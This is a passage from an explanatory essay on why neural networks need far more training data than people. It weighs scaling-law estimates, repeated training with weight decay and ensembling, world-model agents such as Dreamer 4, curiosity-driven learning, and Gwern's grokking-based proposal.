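*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that Hoffmann's team had stopped fitting the constants too early, and re-estimated them from 240 of the models. The original constants (α = 0.339, β = 0.285) give a saving of about 8.5 times, and the corrected ones (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) give 7.1. Patel rounds the saving to 10.

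If unlimited parameters reduced the data needed by a factor of 7.1, 40 trillion tokens would fall to 5.6 trillion, which is still 28,000 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. A network 20 times as large, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about a quarter of the data.

The saving can be larger if the developer didn't start from the best balance of model size and data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely start there, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. More of such a model's loss comes from having too few parameters. For Llama 3, with its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants would cut the data needed by a factor of about 33, to roughly 450 billion tokens, which is still more than 2,000 times the human figure. Patel is therefore right that size alone can't close the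 gap under this formula, but the saving isn't always limited to a factor of 10.

The derivation also assumes a single pass over the text, an unchanged training method, and a text term that is the same for small and large networks. The last assumption fails when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that extra text helped the larger networks more. A formula that links the two terms fitted their results better, and *Skaling* (2026) reports that a linked formula usually predicts better outside the measured range too. In Xu and colleagues' formula, even unlimited parameters save only a limited amount of text.

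A brain is also far outside the range of these experiments. Someone with 100 trillion synapses who takes in 200 million words has one word for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five models with the least text, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were too high for the formula. So the derivation limits what ordinary training can gain from size, but we can't use it to work out what a brain gains.

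If the size of the human brain helps people learn from less data, evolution produced that advantage. But brain size isn't knowledge, and engineers could copy the advantage by building larger networks.

### More passes over less text

Developers can reuse text instead of collecting more. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Further repetition brought worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40.

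A network trained for too many passes over the same text overfits, meaning it memorises details of that text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computing power. With ordinary training, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, so a bigger network was no help unless the training method changed too.

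Kim and colleagues' main change was to strengthen weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. The largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual strength, and larger networks again outperformed smaller ones. The researchers also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. The table shows how many times as much text ordinary training would need to match each method.

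| Method | Best result actually measured | Estimate for unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 | 5.17 |

They expect similar savings with more text, but tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens. In a separate experiment, they trained a pretrained model further on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, their methods beat ordinary training on 73 billion. Their best result was ten points higher than ordinary training on the same 4 billion tokens, but about four of those points came from correcting a poor setting by averaging fewer examples in each update.

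In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used 100 million tokens, roughly the limit in the larger BabyLM track. They made up to 960 passes over this text, saving many versions of the network as they went. They trained each new version partly to imitate the previous one, and averaged the versions' predictions. They report that a standard reference program would need 12.9 times as much text to do as well. But eight networks trained separately had already reached a factor of 10, so the new techniques raised that factor by only about 30 per cent.

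The resulting system correctly answered 49 per cent of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. It learned far better from a childhood's worth of text than an ordinary network would, but it still learned very little science.

Other researchers get more from repeated text by changing the text or the network. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues hide words, reverse the order of a passage or have the model predict a word further ahead, which lets them train productively for hundreds of passes. The brain is very sparse, meaning that most of the possible connections between its neurons are missing. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse artificial networks make better use of repeated text than dense ones.

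These experiments explain part of the difference without evolution. Networks use so much text partly because developers had it and found it cheaper than extra computation. The experiments don't show that brains use the same methods. If brains do something similar, it would be part of the learning rule they inherited.

### Learning from imagined experience

A chess player can learn that a move is bad without making it, by working out how the opponent would respond. A program can do this with a world model, a network that learns from real experience to predict what will happen after each possible action. The program then tries out actions inside the model. It can also replay stored experiences and learn from them again. Brains seem to do something similar. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as during the run, but several times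 faster.

The program in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) uses both techniques to play Atari games. Before each move, it picks a few candidate actions, predicts their consequences and focuses on the most promising ones. It also goes back over old experiences with its current, better model. In one test, it played each of 26 games for only 100,000 steps, or about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, but the results varied enormously.

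| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program started with random parameters, so it had no inherited or learned knowledge of objects, enemies or goals. It still needed only two hours to overtake people in games that mostly reward quick reactions and give points often. In these games, a better way of using experience can make up for lacking all the knowledge a person starts with. The program failed in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Knoche attributes this to its lack of the knowledge people use to judge what is worth trying. That fits the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which players without their usual cues explored almost at random.

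Minecraft is a harder test, because a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before reaching a diamond. DreamerV3, the program in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps of play. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of continuous play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one, though they have already spent many hours learning the game.

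Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. It built a world model from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and practised inside the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first program to obtain diamonds this way, and that it did much better than an earlier OpenAI program while using a hundredth of the data. Dreamer 4 could predict the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the players' key presses and mouse movements. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, which is still a lot of experience by human standards.

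Byrnes objects that imagined experience is still experience the algorithm has to process. He says AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns. He adds that a person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is mostly not paying attention to their senses, so replay takes time away from new experience.

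The objection is good if the question is whether a brain's learning rule is better than a network's. A program that needs millions of imagined games has a slow learning rule, however few real games it plays. But imagined experience still reduces the number of real examples that someone has to supply. People could also be imagining far more than they notice. One reader of Knoche's essay suggests that unconscious simulation might run orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes finds this implausible, and neither offers a measurement.

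Language models currently get little of this benefit. When trained by reward, they make real attempts at a task instead of imagining the results with a separate world model. This may be sensible for programming, since running a program often takes less compute than predicting what it will do, and is more accurate. The lack of a world model can't explain the difference in data for driving, because Waymo and Tesla already train their software in simulated worlds generated by learned models.

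Planning and replay are evolved abilities, but the content of a person's world model comes largely from experience. These abilities are therefore an alternative to inherited knowledge as an explanation for the difference in data.

### Choosing what to learn

A language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, while a child can ask a question or look behind a door. A learner that chooses its examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose an alarm goes off above some temperature, and a learner has to find that threshold on a dial with 1,000 marks. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs 10 tests. If it gets random marks, it has to wait until it has seen both the mark just below the threshold and the mark just above it, which takes about 1,500 examples on average.

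The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that children gain much in this way. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children may watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game almost at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound it made.

These examples show that children don't always choose efficiently, but their choices can still be useful. A child who asks what something is called gets the word they were missing. But choice alone doesn't make a learner efficient. AlphaStar chose its own moves and still trained on thousands of years of play. The program that Dubey and colleagues tested chose its own key presses and was also rewarded for curiosity, but it learned inefficiently too.

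Children's ability to choose what they learn from is partly inherited and partly a matter of circumstances. Evolution gave them curiosity and bodies that can act on it, but any learner could have an environment that responds to its questions. Nobody has measured how many more words a child would need to hear if the child couldn't ask questions.

### A huge network that keeps moving

Gwern's own explanation, published in 2026, combines size with an unusual way of training. Gwern contrasts networks, which remember a great deal but make baffling mistakes, with people, who forget most of what they read but apply what they understand more reliably. Gwern suspects that ordinary training settles too quickly on a solution that relies on memorising and shortcuts, and that gradient descent doesn't travel far enough to find the better solutions that exist.

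The main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking. A small network learning a simple kind of arithmetic first memorises its training examples and gets almost every new problem wrong. If training continues long after it has stopped making errors on those examples, the network sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general method and begins to solve new problems. Strong weight decay makes this more likely.

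Gwern proposes to produce this change on purpose:

1. Build a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters, far more than its data seem to require.
2. Train it on about 100 million words, selected for variety and with duplicates removed.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. Large adjustments push the network out of its current solution, and small ones let it settle into a new one.

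Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and then suddenly improve at many skills. Gwern thinks this could explain why brains are so large, why childhood is long and proceeds in stages, and why people remember so little of it. It might also explain sleep, since the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed that synapses grow stronger while we learn and that sleep weakens them all, which resembles weight decay.

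The proposal accounts for many observations, but mostly ones that Gwern already knew and wanted to explain. It remains untested. Gwern found essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters in this way, or on using such learning rates with large models. Mandal and colleagues did raise and lower the learning rate, with modest gains. But their network had only 18 parameters per token, compared with about a million per word in Gwern's plan, so their results neither confirm nor refute the proposal.

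Computation may not be the main obstacle. Training a network with 100 trillion parameters on one pass over 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a hundredth of what Meta needed to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. But a network that large is very hard to store and run, and nobody knows how many passes it would need.

Gwern also suggests tests that need less compute. Researchers could train small networks on arithmetic and measure errors only on the hardest problems. If the method works, these errors should fall faster with further training than under ordinary training, even if the average score is worse at first.

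If Gwern is right, people inherit a very large brain and a training schedule but hardly any knowledge. A genome could easily specify that brain and schedule. Networks would then need so much data because of a mistake in how developers train them.

### Is a learning method still missing?

Byrnes and Knoche disagree about what remains unexplained after accounting for all these factors. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method is still undiscovered and expects it to need little computation. He guesses that a machine could learn to think at a human level and speed on "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics processor in a home computer. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much the brain computes and only partly on how little data people need.

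Knoche finds that known factors are enough to explain the difference in data: inherited and learned priors, world models, larger networks and better use of each example. Most of these save data by using more computation, so Knoche expects that training a machine that uses them would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best home graphics processor can provide.

They also disagree about driving. Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some known improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. If a formula like the Chinchilla law applies to driving, a small network needs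 extra data to make up for its size, and below a certain size no amount of data is enough.

This reasonably explains some of the miles that Tesla and Waymo have collected, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's challenge, since no one has trained the larger system. Knoche's estimate of two years is about 17,500 hours, hundreds of times as long as a teenager practises driving, so much of the difference would remain unless the teenager's earlier life counts as data.

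Byrnes accepts that a brain could in principle be efficient because it resembles an enormous language model. He rejects this explanation because brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a world model and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. These differences are real, but none of them shows by itself that an unknown method saves a large amount of data. Knoche already lists planning and continued learning among the things language models lack, and agrees that a few ideas for learning new skills this way are still missing.

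Knoche and Gwern both argue that the brain's rule for changing synapses is probably no better than gradient descent, because the biologically realistic rules that researchers have proposed do no better when run on computers. This is weak evidence, because those rules are guesses about how brains learn, and all of them may be wrong.

A successful learner of the kind Knoche describes would show that known ideas are enough, but a failure wouldn't prove Byrnes right, because the designers might have combined the ideas badly. Either way, the question is how far today's methods are from the brain's.

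### Why the savings don't multiply

Unlimited model size reduces the data needed by a factor of 7.1, strong weight decay with ensembling reduces it by a factor of 5.17, and Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of another program's data. If these savings could be multiplied, the total would be a factor of about 3,700. That is more than the 2,000-fold gap in text that remained after a generous allowance for the models' extra knowledge, so inherited knowledge would not be needed to explain the gap.

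The calculation counts some savings more than once. Kim and colleagues' 5.17 is an estimate for networks of unlimited size, so multiplying it by 7.1 counts the benefit of size twice. Mandal and colleagues' 12.9 likewise includes ensembling and strong weight decay. The baselines also differ, since Kim and colleagues compare their method with carefully tuned training on repeated text, while the Chinchilla calculation starts from a single pass. Dreamer 4's hundredfold saving is in Minecraft recordings, and nobody has shown that imagined experience saves nearly as much text.

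Even on the same task, one method can remove the problem that another was solving. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words throughout a passage. With the usual weight decay and 100 million tokens of text, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the ordinary one to 3.42, so the diffusion model lost its advantage. Hiding words during ordinary training still helped, but only about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* similarly treats strong regularisation, ensembling and practice on artificial patterns as "competing answers to one question".

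Some of these factors could save more data together than the product of their separate savings. In Private Eye, planning did little for a program that didn't know what to look for, and a player who can't plan gains little from that knowledge. A program with both might do well where either alone fails. For the same reason, nobody can divide the human advantage into separate shares for brain size, replay, curiosity and inherited knowledge. To find the effect of each, researchers would have to add and remove it in a learner that has the others, and measure how much data the learner needs each time.
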